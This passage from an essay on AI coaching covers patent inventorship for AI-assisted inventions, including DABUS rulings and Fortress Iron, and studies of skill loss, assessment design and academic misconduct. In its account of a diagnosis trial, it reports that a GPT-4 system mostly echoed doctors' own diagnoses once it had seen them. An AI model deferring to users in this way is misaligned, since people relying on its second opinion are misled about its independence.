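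The guidance doesn't bind courts. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) calls it examination policy, which another administration could change, rather than an interpretation of the statute. In November, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported, based on an alert from Nixon Peabody, that judges had not yet taken a position on the Office's approach. Examiners presume that the people named on the application are the true inventors, so they will seldom investigate. A competitor is much more likely to raise the problem years later, when the patent owner sues for infringement and the competitor's lawyers can demand the chat logs.

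### The chemist's three claims

A patent ends with numbered claims, which define what its owner can stop others from doing. Lawyers analyse conception claim by claim, and each claim needs at least one human who contributed to its conception, according to Fox Rothschild's *AI-Generated Inventions*. Suppose the chemist's patent has three:

1. The new molecule.
2. Treating the disease with any drug that blocks the protein, on a dosing schedule that the chemist found by experiment.
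3. Treating the disease with the new molecule on that schedule.

| Claim | February 2024 guidance | November 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Molecule | Probably fails if the synthesis was routine | Passes only if the chemist can conceive the molecule by reading about it |
| 2. Schedule | Passes | Passes |
| 3. Molecule on that schedule | Probably passes | Probably passes, but a strict reading raises the same doubt as claim 1 |

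For claim 1, the chemist gave the coach a protein and a list of desired properties, which looks more like a goal than a solution. Making and testing the molecule was hard work, but it may count only as reduction to practice. The chemist would have a stronger case if the coach had supplied only a structure, no known method could produce it, and the chemist had worked out a new one, because conception of a chemical requires a method of making it. Sterne Kessler's *AI Is Inventing Molecules*, a law firm's summary of an article in the law review IDEA, cites *Falana v. Kent State University* as a case in which such a contribution could make someone a joint inventor. The 2024 approach allowed for this, but under the 2025 guidance the chemist would also need to have conceived the structure.

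Inventorship of claim 2 is clear under either version. The chemist had no definite schedule in mind until the experiments produced one, so conception and reduction to practice happened together, and the coach had no part in either.

The two approaches treat claim 3 differently. Under the Pannu factors, finding the schedule is probably a significant contribution to the combination, so it doesn't matter that the molecule came from the coach. Under the 2025 guidance, the chemist must have had the whole combination in mind. If an inventor may take a component from a tool, as from a textbook, the chemist conceived the combination by deciding to use that component in a new way. If the chemist must also have originated the component, claim 3 fails along with claim 1.

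The chemist may instead have picked the molecule from a list. Sterne Kessler describes a search for new antibiotics in which an AI generated 30 million candidates, which filtering and selection reduced to a list of 22. Human scientists made and tested these and found that one, DN1, was potent. *Burroughs Wellcome* suggests that if the list gave complete structures and the synthesis was routine, the tests only confirmed what the list already contained. But the people who designed the filters might have contributed to the conception if their choices largely determined which structures survived.

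IPWatchdog argues that an engineer who can explain why one candidate works and the others don't has, in substance, described the invention as the law requires. Such an explanation is good evidence that the engineer exercised judgment. But in *Burroughs Wellcome* the Federal Circuit held that an inventor's reasons are irrelevant to conception, so a person who picks a molecule on a hunch can still conceive it. Even an excellent explanation may have come from the coach, along with the molecule.

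### Conceiving an answer or learning it

Suppose the coach's reply contains the full structure, a workable synthesis and the disease the molecule should treat. The chemist reads and understands all of it. A definite and permanent idea of the complete invention has formed in the chemist's mind, and only ordinary skill is needed to carry it out. Under the wording of the test, the chemist seems to have conceived the molecule.

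But the same would be true if a colleague had emailed the reply, and then the colleague would be the sole inventor, however well the chemist understood the email. Patent lawyers say that a person who takes a complete idea from someone else has derived it. Since the chemist has the same idea in both cases, conception must depend partly on where the idea came from. On this argument, the chemist who reads the coach's answer has learned the invention without conceiving it.

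The weak point is that the Patent Act's procedure for derivation disputes requires one individual to have taken the invention from another. An AI coach isn't an individual, so nobody can bring that complaint on its behalf. A defender of the chemist's claim can say that the law treats the first person to have the idea as the inventor, and that no one has yet had an idea that exists only in a machine's output.

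The USPTO also cites older cases in which inventors freely used other people's ideas. The Supreme Court held in the nineteenth century that Samuel Morse lost no credit for the telegraph by getting information from books or from scientists. These cases support claim 3 better than claim 1, because Morse used what he learned about electricity and magnetism to design a telegraph. His claim to the invention would have been much weaker if a scientist had handed him the finished design.

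Another argument for the chemist relies on the rule that an inventor has to recognise what they have. In *Invitrogen Corp. v. Clontech Laboratories, Inc.* (2005), the Federal Circuit held that researchers who make something without appreciating its claimed feature have not yet conceived the invention. A chemist who accidentally spills two liquids together and notices that they form a useful glue can be the glue's inventor. Perhaps the coach's output is like that accident, and the first person to see its value conceives the invention.

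That argument is strongest when the coach's output doesn't show why it is valuable. If the coach suggests a molecule as a painkiller and the chemist notices that it kills bacteria, the antibacterial use is the chemist's discovery. But if the coach has already explained what the molecule is for and why it should work, there is little left for the chemist to notice. We may doubt that a machine appreciates anything, which is a reason to deny that the coach is an inventor but doesn't show that the chemist is one.

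The USPTO's rule for plants also counts against the chemist. To patent a new plant variety, a person must have helped create it, as well as recognizing that it was unique and reproducing it. The Office takes this rule from *In re Beineke*, a 2012 case about oak trees that the applicant had found already growing, and also applies it to plants developed with AI. It would be odd to refuse a patent to someone who found a tree but grant one to someone who read about a molecule, though the rule doesn't decide the molecule's case because plants have their own section of the Patent Act.

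The better view is that someone who only reads and understands a complete answer has learned it rather than conceived it, so claim 1 would have no human inventor. A court might still prefer the other view, because this one could leave a valuable drug without its most important patent. Most real projects will be less clear-cut, since people reject suggestions, change them and ask for more, and the details of that exchange could determine who conceived what.

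The surviving records therefore matter a great deal. The alert reported by 商傳媒 contrasts a narrow request, which gives an AI the genetic data of particular cancer patients and asks for genes that meet stated conditions, with a broad one, which asks it to find any possible treatment in all the available data. With the broad request, the inventor needs evidence of creative selection or testing afterwards. IPWatchdog recommends keeping the rejected options and the reasons for rejecting them, which companies tend to throw away. Memory is a poor substitute for these records. Inventors must declare that they believe they are the original inventors, but in the memory experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people claimed as their own most of the AI ideas they had written up, so a chemist could easily sign that declaration in good faith and be wrong.

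### When an inventor is missing

A patent must name all of its inventors and nobody else. Unless they have agreed otherwise, each inventor starts as an equal owner of the whole patent, and one co-owner can normally use the invention without paying the others. Section 256 of the Patent Act allows errors in the list of inventors to be corrected. In *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc.* (2026), the Federal Circuit dealt with an error that the owner couldn't correct.

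The owner of Fortress, a railing company, had the idea of selling cable railing as assembled panels. In the prototype, the cables rotated when tightened. Two employees of a Chinese quality-control firm, Alfonso Lin and Hua-Ping Huang, suggested changes that went into the final design, but the two patents named only Fortress's owner and one of its employees. Fortress sued a competitor in 2021 and later agreed that Lin and Huang were co-inventors. It found Lin and added him to the patents. Huang had left his job in 2016 without leaving contact details, and Fortress couldn't find him.

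Section 256 lets a court correct a patent only after notice to "all parties concerned" and a hearing. Fortress argued that Huang was not a concerned party because being added could only benefit him. The court disagreed and held that a co-inventor is always entitled to notice. It also held that a patent with a wrong list of inventors is invalid if the law provides no way to correct it, so Fortress lost both patents.

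The case had nothing to do with AI, but lawyers quickly applied it to AI. Within two weeks, Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) warned patent owners about it, asking what happens if a patent names humans and a lawsuit then reveals that an AI conceived the whole invention, since nobody can add an AI to the list of inventors. Volpe Koenig's *If AI Can Be Rightfully Named as a Joint Inventor* also says the ruling matters far beyond patents that omit a human inventor. The alert that 商傳媒 reports goes further and warns that one claim without a human inventor could be a "poison pill" that invalidates the entire patent, including claims that humans conceived.

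If the chemist's patent contained only claim 1 and the coach conceived the molecule, *Fortress Iron* would be a serious threat. The patent would name someone who was not an inventor, and removing that name would leave nobody. But the case gives much less support to the poison-pill theory when the patent contains all three claims, because the chemist is an inventor of claim 2 and probably of claim 3. The court required the patent to name every individual who invented, and the coach isn't an individual, so the list omits nobody. Claim 1 could fail for lack of an inventor while the others survived. The Patent Act also presumes each claim valid independently of the others.

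However, Fortress lost its patents entirely, and the court didn't ask which claims Huang had contributed to. A judge who considered the AI an inventor who can't lawfully be named might likewise invalidate the chemist's entire patent. That would be hard to reconcile with *Thaler v. Vidal*, but a cautious company could put claim 1 in a separate patent so that its failure doesn't endanger claims 2 and 3.

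IPWatchdog notes that challengers must prove a patent invalid by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard, and a record too thin to show who conceived an invention may also be too thin to show that the named inventor didn't. That helps the patent owner less when the coach has kept a full transcript. Cooley's *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) predicts that challengers will attack AI-assisted antibody patents on inventorship and on whether they describe the invention well enough for others to make it.

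In May, Fortress Iron's *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026) asked the court to reconsider. The company had found Huang after the ruling and applied to the USPTO to add him. It argued that the decision gives every co-inventor a "kill switch", since even someone who has assigned away all their rights could object to being named. The National Law Review suggests applying for a reissued patent when an inventor can't be found. These steps address a missing inventor, so they wouldn't help when the contributor is an AI coach.

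### DABUS in other countries

Thaler filed for patents on DABUS's output in many countries, so we can compare how courts treat the same machine. The inventions included a food container and a device for attracting attention.

| Country | Court and date | Can DABUS be the inventor? | Could the application go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal Circuit, August 2022 | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Supreme Court, December 2023 | No | No |
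| Germany | Federal Court of Justice, June 2024 | No | Yes, with Thaler as inventor |
| Switzerland | Federal Administrative Court, June 2025 | No | Yes, with Thaler as inventor |
| Japan | Intellectual Property High Court, January 2025, final in March 2026 | No | No |

The British judges were unanimous that DABUS "is not a person at all". They said they were not deciding the broader question of whether inventions by autonomous machines should be patentable, as Insurance Journal (2023) reports. They also held that owning the machine did not entitle Thaler to the rights. But Thaler had never claimed to be the inventor, and the court remarked that the result might well have been different if he had said he used DABUS as a tool.

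In Germany, Thaler offered his own name as a fallback. The court accepted an application that named him as inventor and added that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention. The judges thought it was enough for a person to have significantly influenced the result, and that no existing system invents without any human preparation or influence. Malte Köllner, the patent attorney for DABUS, argued in World IP Review that the rest of Europe could take the same approach. The Swiss court also accepted Thaler as inventor, because he had taken part in the AI's process and recognised its output as an invention. On that reasoning, our chemist could probably be named for claim 1.

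Japan took the strictest position. The Intellectual Property High Court (2025) held that the Patent Act allows patents only for inventions by natural persons, so nobody can patent what an AI invents autonomously. Thaler warned that applicants would respond by falsely naming humans as inventors, and that nobody would have standing to challenge the resulting patents for misappropriation. The judges accepted that such problems might exist under current law but left them to the legislature. Japan's Supreme Court dismissed the appeal on 4 March 2026, making the judgment final, according to SOFTIC, a Japanese organisation concerned with software and law.

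These rulings differ more about what a human inventor has to do than about whether a machine can be one. All five courts refused to name DABUS as an inventor, and India also requires human inventors, according to Singh, Sareen and Joshi in *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions*. The Japanese judgment doesn't prevent a person who conceives an invention with an AI's help from patenting it. The rulings also differ partly because Thaler asked for different things in different countries. A person whom a German court accepts as the inventor may still not qualify in the United States, where a competitor could challenge whether that person conceived each claim. The USPTO also won't let a US application claim the filing date of an earlier foreign application that names only an AI as inventor.

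### Name the AI, name its user or refuse the patent

Naming the AI as the inventor would most candidly record where the idea came from. The case against it is weaker than the case against AI authors, because an inventor doesn't have to answer for an invention the way an author does for a paper. Harvard's Lawrence Lessig and other academics supported Thaler at the US Supreme Court. They argued that the Federal Circuit's ruling put billions of dollars of investment at risk and contradicted the statute's plain language, according to ThePrint. But an AI can't own a patent, sell it or sign the inventor's declaration. A law that allowed AI inventors would still need a rule for which person or company gets the rights.

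A legislature could instead treat the AI's user as the inventor by rule, which is close to what the German and Swiss courts did. Everyone would know whom to name, and a company could buy the rights from that person in the usual way. The rule would need to define the user for cases where one employee sets up the system, another types the prompt and a third chooses among the results. It would also change what being an inventor means, because a patent is now some evidence that the inventor had a good idea and would then show only that the inventor had access to a good coach.

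Refusing patents makes some sense if AI produces ideas so easily that nobody needs a reward for having them. In the drug industry, however, most of the money goes on trials after someone has found the molecule, and a patent stops rivals from copying the drug once those trials succeed. Regulators also provide some protection. In the US, for example, competitors generally can't rely on the original company's trial data for a new chemical drug for five years. Sterne Kessler expects uncertainty about patents to push companies towards secrecy where they can manage it and to reduce investment in AI-driven drug development. A manufacturing process is easier to keep secret than a molecule on sale, which rivals can analyse.

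Refusing patents on inventions that an AI proposed also gives people a strong reason to exaggerate their own part. A company that would lose a drug patent by admitting that the coach found the molecule will be tempted to say that the chemist did. Sterne Kessler proposes to remove that temptation by letting the owner of an invention file without naming an inventor. Congress would replace "individual" with "inventive entity" in parts of the Patent Act, repeal the requirement to identify inventors and take their declarations, and let any owner apply. A patent's validity would then depend on ownership and on how well the patent discloses the invention. The article rejects the simpler option of forgiving AI-related mistakes about inventorship, because applicants could then overstate their own part without risk.

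This seems the most promising of the four proposals, but it goes further than the problem requires. Human inventors would lose an official record of their work, which they use to show employers what they have done. Congress could keep the present rule for claims a human conceived, and let the owner file without an inventor only for claims the application says an AI conceived. The chemist would then appear as inventor on claims 2 and 3, and the company would state that claim 1 came from the coach.

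Such a law wouldn't have to grant a patent for everything a coach produces, because an invention must also not be obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. If ordinary chemists all have the same coach and a simple prompt reliably produces the molecule, a court could reasonably find the molecule obvious, whoever thought of it first. That resembles Guo's rule for mathematical papers, but a patent examiner would have to judge by the tools available when the company filed its application.

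## Competence with the coach and without it

A patent or paper records what a person has already done. An employer who hires a chemist because of one cares more about whether the chemist can find the next molecule, which may have to be done with a different coach or with none. Degrees and licences are meant to help predict this, but AI coaches have made these credentials harder to interpret, even when nobody has cheated.

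### The inference behind a credential

A credential depends on an inference from a test to later work:

1. The candidate did well on a sample of tasks under test conditions.
2. Whatever produced that performance will also be there when the candidate works.
3. So the candidate will probably do similar tasks well at work.

People seldom state the second step. Tests always differ from work in some ways. A driving test, for example, is short and has an examiner in the passenger seat. Most of these differences have little effect on the result, but a coach that supplies most of it has a large effect.

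If students can use the coach in the test but not at work, the credential overstates what they can do on the job. The master's student's grade reflects what the student and the coach did together, but an employer that doesn't allow AI needs the student to do the work alone. In a green paper on AI in education, the University of Sydney (2026) calls this risk "superficial or illusory achievement".

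If people have a coach at work, banning it from the test creates the opposite problem, because it is hard to predict how well a person and a coach will do together. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which doctors scored 74% on diagnostic cases without GPT-4 and 76% with it. The model alone scored 92%. A hospital that knew only how the doctors and the model scored separately might have expected the doctors to reach at least 92% with the model's help. A ban can also fail people who would work very well with a coach, such as an engineer with excellent judgment who has forgotten the details of a programming language.

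| | Coach at work | No coach at work |
|---|---|---|
| **Coach allowed in the test** | Sound, if the coach is similar | Overstates what the person can do |
| **Coach banned from the test** | Doesn't show how well the person uses the coach | Sound |

### A pilot, a nurse and a programmer

Most jobs fall between the two columns, because the coach is available on most days but not all. Whether to certify the person alone, the person with the coach, or both depends mainly on how suddenly the coach can fail and how much harm would follow before anyone could replace it.

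Autopilots raise the same problem as AI coaches. An autopilot flies most of a long flight and can disconnect without warning. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors. The crew put the plane into a stall, and all 228 people on board died. Pilots therefore have to be able to fly without the autopilot, but testing only that skill isn't enough. They also have to understand what the automation is doing and notice when it goes wrong, so they need one certificate for flying without it and another for flying with it.

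A nurse might use software that calculates doses and warns about drug interactions. The software is usually available and makes fewer arithmetic mistakes than a tired person, so patients gain little from a nurse's skill at long division. But nurses still need to notice when a dose is ten times too high because someone mistyped the patient's weight, and during a cardiac arrest they may have no time to consult the software. It makes sense to test nurses without the software on rough estimates and emergencies, and with it on everything else.

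If a programmer's AI coach stops working, the work can usually wait until the next day, so an employer would probably learn more by watching a candidate build something with their usual coach than by asking them to write code from memory. The test should still include finding faults in the coach's code, since someone has to approve it. Programmers who maintain hospital or aircraft systems are in a position more like a pilot's, because they may have to repair a failure quickly even if the coach is unavailable.

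Society may need people who can work without AI, even if no single employer would pay for that ability. Etingof and Gerovitch compare mathematicians to fire departments, which a town maintains for emergencies. They argue that expertise takes years to build and constant practice to keep, so nobody can create it at the moment it is needed.

### Someone who can't check the coach

Suppose a coach prepares tax returns correctly 95% of the time, and a clerk forwards each one unread. If competence requires only reliability, the clerk seems competent with the coach, since 95% of the clerk's returns are also correct. We rely on instruments we can't check, and we don't call a nurse incompetent for trusting a thermometer.

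But a certificate for this clerk would really describe the coach's competence. Anyone else could forward the returns just as well, and the certificate would be uninformative once the company replaced the coach with another version.

A person who checks can improve on the coach or make its work worse. Let e be the share of answers the coach gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the person catches and repairs, and f the share of correct answers that the person wrongly changes. Then:

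Share of final answers that are right = (1 − e) × (1 − f) + e × c

In an invented example, a coach is wrong 5% of the time (e), and the person using it repairs 60% of its errors (c). If the person also spoils 1% of the correct answers (f), 97% of the final answers are right. If f is 5%, only 93% are right, compared with 95% if the person forwards everything unread. Checking helps only if f is smaller than e × c ÷ (1 − e), or about 3.2% here. People need better judgment to overrule a good coach than a poor one. If the coach is wrong only 1% of the time and the person still repairs 60% of its errors, the limit on f falls to about 0.6%.

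A 2026 trial shows how hard it can be for doctors to improve on an AI's work. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested 70 US doctors on written cases with a version of GPT-4 customised for joint diagnosis. Doctors averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered first and then saw the AI's opinion, and 85% when the AI went first. The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from the doctors' scores with it.

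Bjerre cites this trial to argue that outside help can improve a doctor's judgment, and the results support that. When doctors answered first and then saw the AI's opinion, they did better on the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and worse in 8%. However, the trial provides no evidence that the doctors' judgment became better than the AI's.

The AI's second opinion was also less independent than it looked. The system had instructions to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer. Yet in a sample of cases where it had the doctor's answer, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first. Someone who tests a coach by first telling it what they think may just get their own opinion back.

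A person can be competent with a coach without being able to verify every answer. If others have measured the coach's reliability on this kind of task, it can be enough to recognise an unusual case and know when to ask for help. Someone who can't do even that is relying on luck not to get an unusual case. A professional's duty of care may demand considerably more than these two abilities.

An ordinary exam taken with a coach would barely test whether someone can catch the coach's mistakes. If the coach is wrong 5% of the time, a 20-question exam will contain one of its errors on average, and more than a third of such exams will contain none, so examiners would have to plant mistakes. A course in AI literacy is no substitute for this test. In one trial in Sánchez's review, bad advice from a model still misled doctors who had taken such a course.

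### What coached people can do afterwards

People may also lose, or never acquire, the ability to work alone. Work done with a coach is poor evidence of whether this is happening, because performance during practice can improve even when people aren't learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the data companies collect on AI use reveal much more about how people use the abilities they already have than about whether they are forming new ones. A firm can see its output grow without knowing what its junior staff could do unaided.

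Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared students' performance with and without AI tutors in high-school mathematics in Turkey. Nearly a thousand students took part in sessions covering about 15% of the curriculum in three grades. Some practised with a tutor that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and others with one that withheld answers and gave hints based on guidance from teachers. According to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint-based tutor raised them by 127%. Once the researchers took the tools away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had never had either tool.

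The hint-based tutor largely avoided that harm. It more than doubled practice scores, but students showed no comparable gain when they worked alone. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have greatly overestimated what either group could do without the tool.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar test on 52 programmers, more than half of whom had coded for at least seven years. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

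The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, a fairly large effect (Cohen's d of 0.74), according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. The widest gap in scores was on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code, so the assistant seems to have weakened the ability people need to check its work.

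Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI into six patterns of use:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, later had it write all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find or fix faults again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
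| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

People in the last three rows did about as well as the group without AI, or better. These groups are tiny, though, and nobody assigned people to them, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The quiz also came right after the tasks, so we don't know what anyone remembered a month later.

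Experts might lose a skill they already have. In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported on 19 doctors in Poland who performed colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. Their clinics had introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. The study compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, some before the system arrived and some after it had become routine. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and that overreliance on AI might partly explain it.

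Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so the patients or the doctors' workload might have changed too. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

A later trial in Norway didn't find deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used an AI polyp detector. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% before the AI to 39.5% with it, then fell to 36.3% afterward. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rate after using the AI was no better than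 their rate before. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward.

The Norwegian results are hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish one, but they don't rule out a smaller loss. The experienced doctors in Norway found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. Three of the seven less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. A small retrospective study of six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), suggests a gain instead, since those who had trained with AI did better independent work.

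Programmers who use an AI assistant are probably a better guide to what an AI coach does to a learner than doctors who use a detector. The assistant can write a whole program and leave the programmer with nothing to do, whereas the doctor still has to look at the spot the detector marks on the screen and decide.

### Why the form of help matters

Learners who get the answer straight away don't try the problem themselves, and trying is often how they learn. A hint still leaves them most of the problem to work out. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own, which the researchers think made them better at debugging.

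Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed the research for Stanford in November 2026. Of the 1,686 papers in their collection, they found only 52 with strong evidence of cause and effect, 42 of which concerned tools for students. AI seemed to do more for learning when students used it to understand material than when they used it to produce work. But neither use helped consistently, so it would be too simple to conclude that students learn from hints and not from answers.

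Some of the studies in the review conflict. In one, 199 US college students learned more from a chatbot that immediately gave the correct answer and an explanation than from one that began with encouragement and hints. This is nearly the opposite of the Turkish result. Walker and colleagues note that the Turkish tutor used teachers' guidance and withheld the answers, while the hints in the American study came from the AI, which eventually revealed the answer. A vague hint may take up a student's time and effort without teaching anything.

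In another study, 211 US undergraduates used either AI or traditional resources to learn an unfamiliar technical topic. Those who used AI knew more immediately afterward and a week later. Their gains lasted better if they had mainly asked the AI for explanations than if they had mainly had it draft their essays. As with the programmers, the students chose how to use the AI.

How the learner uses the help therefore seems to matter at least as much as where the help falls on the five-step scale. The two programmers with the highest scores started by having the assistant write the code, as did those who delegated everything, but then asked it questions until they understood the code.

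Much of this evidence comes from short experiments, but one study in the review examined an online mathematics platform that US students were already using. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on practice problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs, which were harder to enter. In supervised tests, they then did worse on the easy-to-paste problems relative to those with graphs. This is consistent with some students having skipped the practice, though it doesn't show what any particular student did. The review found no evidence on long-term learning, so it is unknown whether such effects last.

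### Two lanes at the University of Sydney

A university that wants to certify what its students can do without AI has to know whether they used it. Shen and Tamkin found this difficult in their pilot studies. Although participants had no degree at stake, 35% of those who were supposed to work without AI in the first pilot used it anyway. After stricter warnings, 25% still did, and the researchers moved to another recruitment platform where they could record participants' screens.

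The University of Sydney has built its assessment policy around this problem. University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* and its slides on the scheme divide all assessment into two kinds:

| | Secure lane | Open lane |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To establish what a student has learned | To help the student learn |
| Supervision | In person | None |
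| AI | The examiner may allow, restrict or ban it | Allowed, and teachers may not restrict it |
| Planned mainly for | The whole degree programme | Each unit of study |

The scheme is deliberately binary. It does not allow unsupervised essays in which students may use AI to plan but not to write, because nobody could tell who had followed the rule. Separate misconduct procedures still exist, but the value of the degree no longer depends on catching people who break such rules.

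Only the secure lane can certify a student's ability, either with a coach or without one. An open assignment shows that the student produced good work with an unknown amount of help, whereas a supervised task with a known coach shows what the student can do with that coach. A university could give matched tasks in the same room, some with the coach, some without it and some with errors planted in the coach's answers, and report the results separately. Sánchez likewise recommends measuring doctors' performance both with and without AI.

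Australia's higher education regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), has pushed universities in the same direction. In its guidance, TEQSA asks them to form trustworthy judgments about what students have learned and to prepare students for a society in which AI is everywhere. *Why banning the banning of AI in assessment*, an essay defending Sydney's policy, presents the two lanes as a way to do both. TEQSA also announced that it would rely more on regulation from 2026.

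### Oral examination and the hiring of mathematicians

In an oral exam, an examiner can ask the student why the chapter defines its central term as it does, then raise an objection that the chapter doesn't consider. A student who had the coach write the argument and later mastered it could answer the first question well. That answer would show real understanding, which may be all an employer wants. It wouldn't show that the student could have thought of the argument, so an examiner who wants to know that has to set a new problem.

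The exam also has to take place in person. Sydney's list of assessments at risk from AI includes online oral exams, along with podcasts and videos that use the student's own face and voice.

Etingof and Gerovitch would apply the same idea to whole careers. In their October 2026 proposal, they ask mathematics departments to stop hiring on papers alone and to consider talks, interviews, sustained conversation and letters from people who know the candidate well. They would value a theorem proved with heavy AI help as highly as one proved without it, and they advise committees to "assess mathematicians, not the provenance of their theorems". They do not need Guo's subtractions because they no longer treat a paper as a measure of its author.

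They would also change how students qualify. Students would take oral exams as well as supervised written tests, and a doctoral thesis would no longer need to contain the first proof of a result, since its originality could lie in a question, a method or a connection. They describe a small research group in which students and a faculty member first discuss a problem without AI. The faculty member then asks an AI to respond to their notes, and the students divide up the reply to study and check it. The group would judge itself by how much its members had grown as well as by its mathematics.

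The proposal fits the evidence on learning, because the students think before the AI answers and then have to work through its answer. As a way to hire people, it is less fair than judging written proofs. A mathematician at an unknown university could once send a proof to a journal, and it counted as much as anyone else's. Conversation favours people who are fluent in English, at ease with strangers and able to travel, and letters based on personal contact favour those who are already well connected. A department can reduce this bias by asking every candidate to work through the same unfamiliar problem, with time to prepare, but it can't make conversation as anonymous as a written proof.

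### Costs and fairness

A 20-minute oral exam for each of 300 students takes 100 hours, the same as spending 20 minutes marking each of 300 essays. Oral exams cost more because a second examiner doubles the hours and because everyone has to be found a time and a room, whereas essays can be marked whenever the examiner is free. Planning secure assessment across a whole degree keeps the number of oral exams down, but each one then counts for more, so a student who is ill or panics on the day has more to lose.

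*The off-ramp*, an essay opposing the two-lane approach, argues that the approach will roll back inclusive education because universities will award degrees on the basis of secure assessments alone. Supervised exams at a fixed time are harder for many disabled students, people who look after children and those who live far from campus. Take-home work had removed some of these barriers. A companion essay, also called *The off ramp*, calls teaching AI skills through open assignments "terrible pedagogy". The Turkish trial partly supports that worry, since unrestricted access to a chatbot left students worse off. However, a university can design open assignments that require more than a finished answer.

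Letting unsupervised essays decide degrees is also unfair, because students who follow the rules compete with students who don't, and those who can pay for a better coach have an advantage. If employers stop trusting degrees, graduates without family connections or a famous university are harmed most. These are good reasons to keep some secure assessment, but they don't justify making all of it timed exams in a hall. A student can show the same ability in a longer session, in a smaller room or in a series of short conversations during the year.

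Some disputes about adjustments are easier to settle once the university has specified what it is certifying. If a history degree certifies that someone can reason from evidence, a dyslexic student can use a spelling tool in the secure exam without making the result a less reliable measure of that ability. A tool that suggests which evidence matters would make the result less reliable for every student, unless the degree certifies that its holder can do the work with such a tool.

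## When coaching counts as academic misconduct

Coaching counts as academic misconduct when a student misleads an assessor about whose work is being marked. If a university allows AI on a take-home essay and doesn't ask students to report it, a student who hands in the coach's work has deceived nobody, though the degree may still overstate what the student can do. A university that alleges misconduct is accusing a person, so it needs evidence of what the student did as well as doubts about the mark.

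Universities had names for several kinds of misconduct long before AI:

- Plagiarism is using someone's words or ideas without acknowledging the source.
- Collusion is getting more help from another person than the rules allow on work that should be the student's own.
- Contract cheating is getting someone else to do the work, usually for money.

Many codes also have a broader offence that can cover software. The University of Waterloo's *Summary of Discipline Cases*, for example, lists "unauthorized aids or assistance as defined by the course instructor" separately from plagiarism and unauthorised collaboration.

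### Which offence an AI coach resembles

| Step of help | Nearest human helper | Nearest offence, if the student hides forbidden help |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | Tutor or librarian | Usually none outside an exam |
| Correction | Proofreader | Collusion, if the changes go beyond language |
| Worked explanation | Lecturer or textbook | Plagiarism, if the student takes the ideas without saying so |
| Draft | Ghostwriter | Plagiarism or collusion |
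| Finished result | Essay-writing service | Contract cheating |

AI coaching only loosely fits the older offences of plagiarism and contract cheating. Plagiarism usually denies an author credit and misleads the reader. An AI coach probably has no claim to credit, so the only wrong left is misleading the reader. In contract cheating, the student has to find and pay a writer, who can later give evidence. An AI coach costs little or nothing, and the only evidence may be a chat log that the student can delete. A separate offence of unauthorised assistance therefore describes most AI cases better than either older offence does.

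The amount of help a student receives doesn't determine whether it counts as misconduct. Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, wrote a history essay with a tutor from the university's own support programme, which costs $5,000 a semester. His family says tutors helped him refine essays sentence by sentence, according to The College Fix's *Plagiarism expert warns of AI false positives following Adelphi University lawsuit*. Adelphi didn't object to the tutoring but accused him of using software to generate the essay, which he denied.

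Human help can also count as misconduct. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews students' complaints against universities in England and Wales, agreed with a university that an outside tutor's help amounted to collusion because it went beyond what the university's proofreading policy allowed. The case is one of six in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025).

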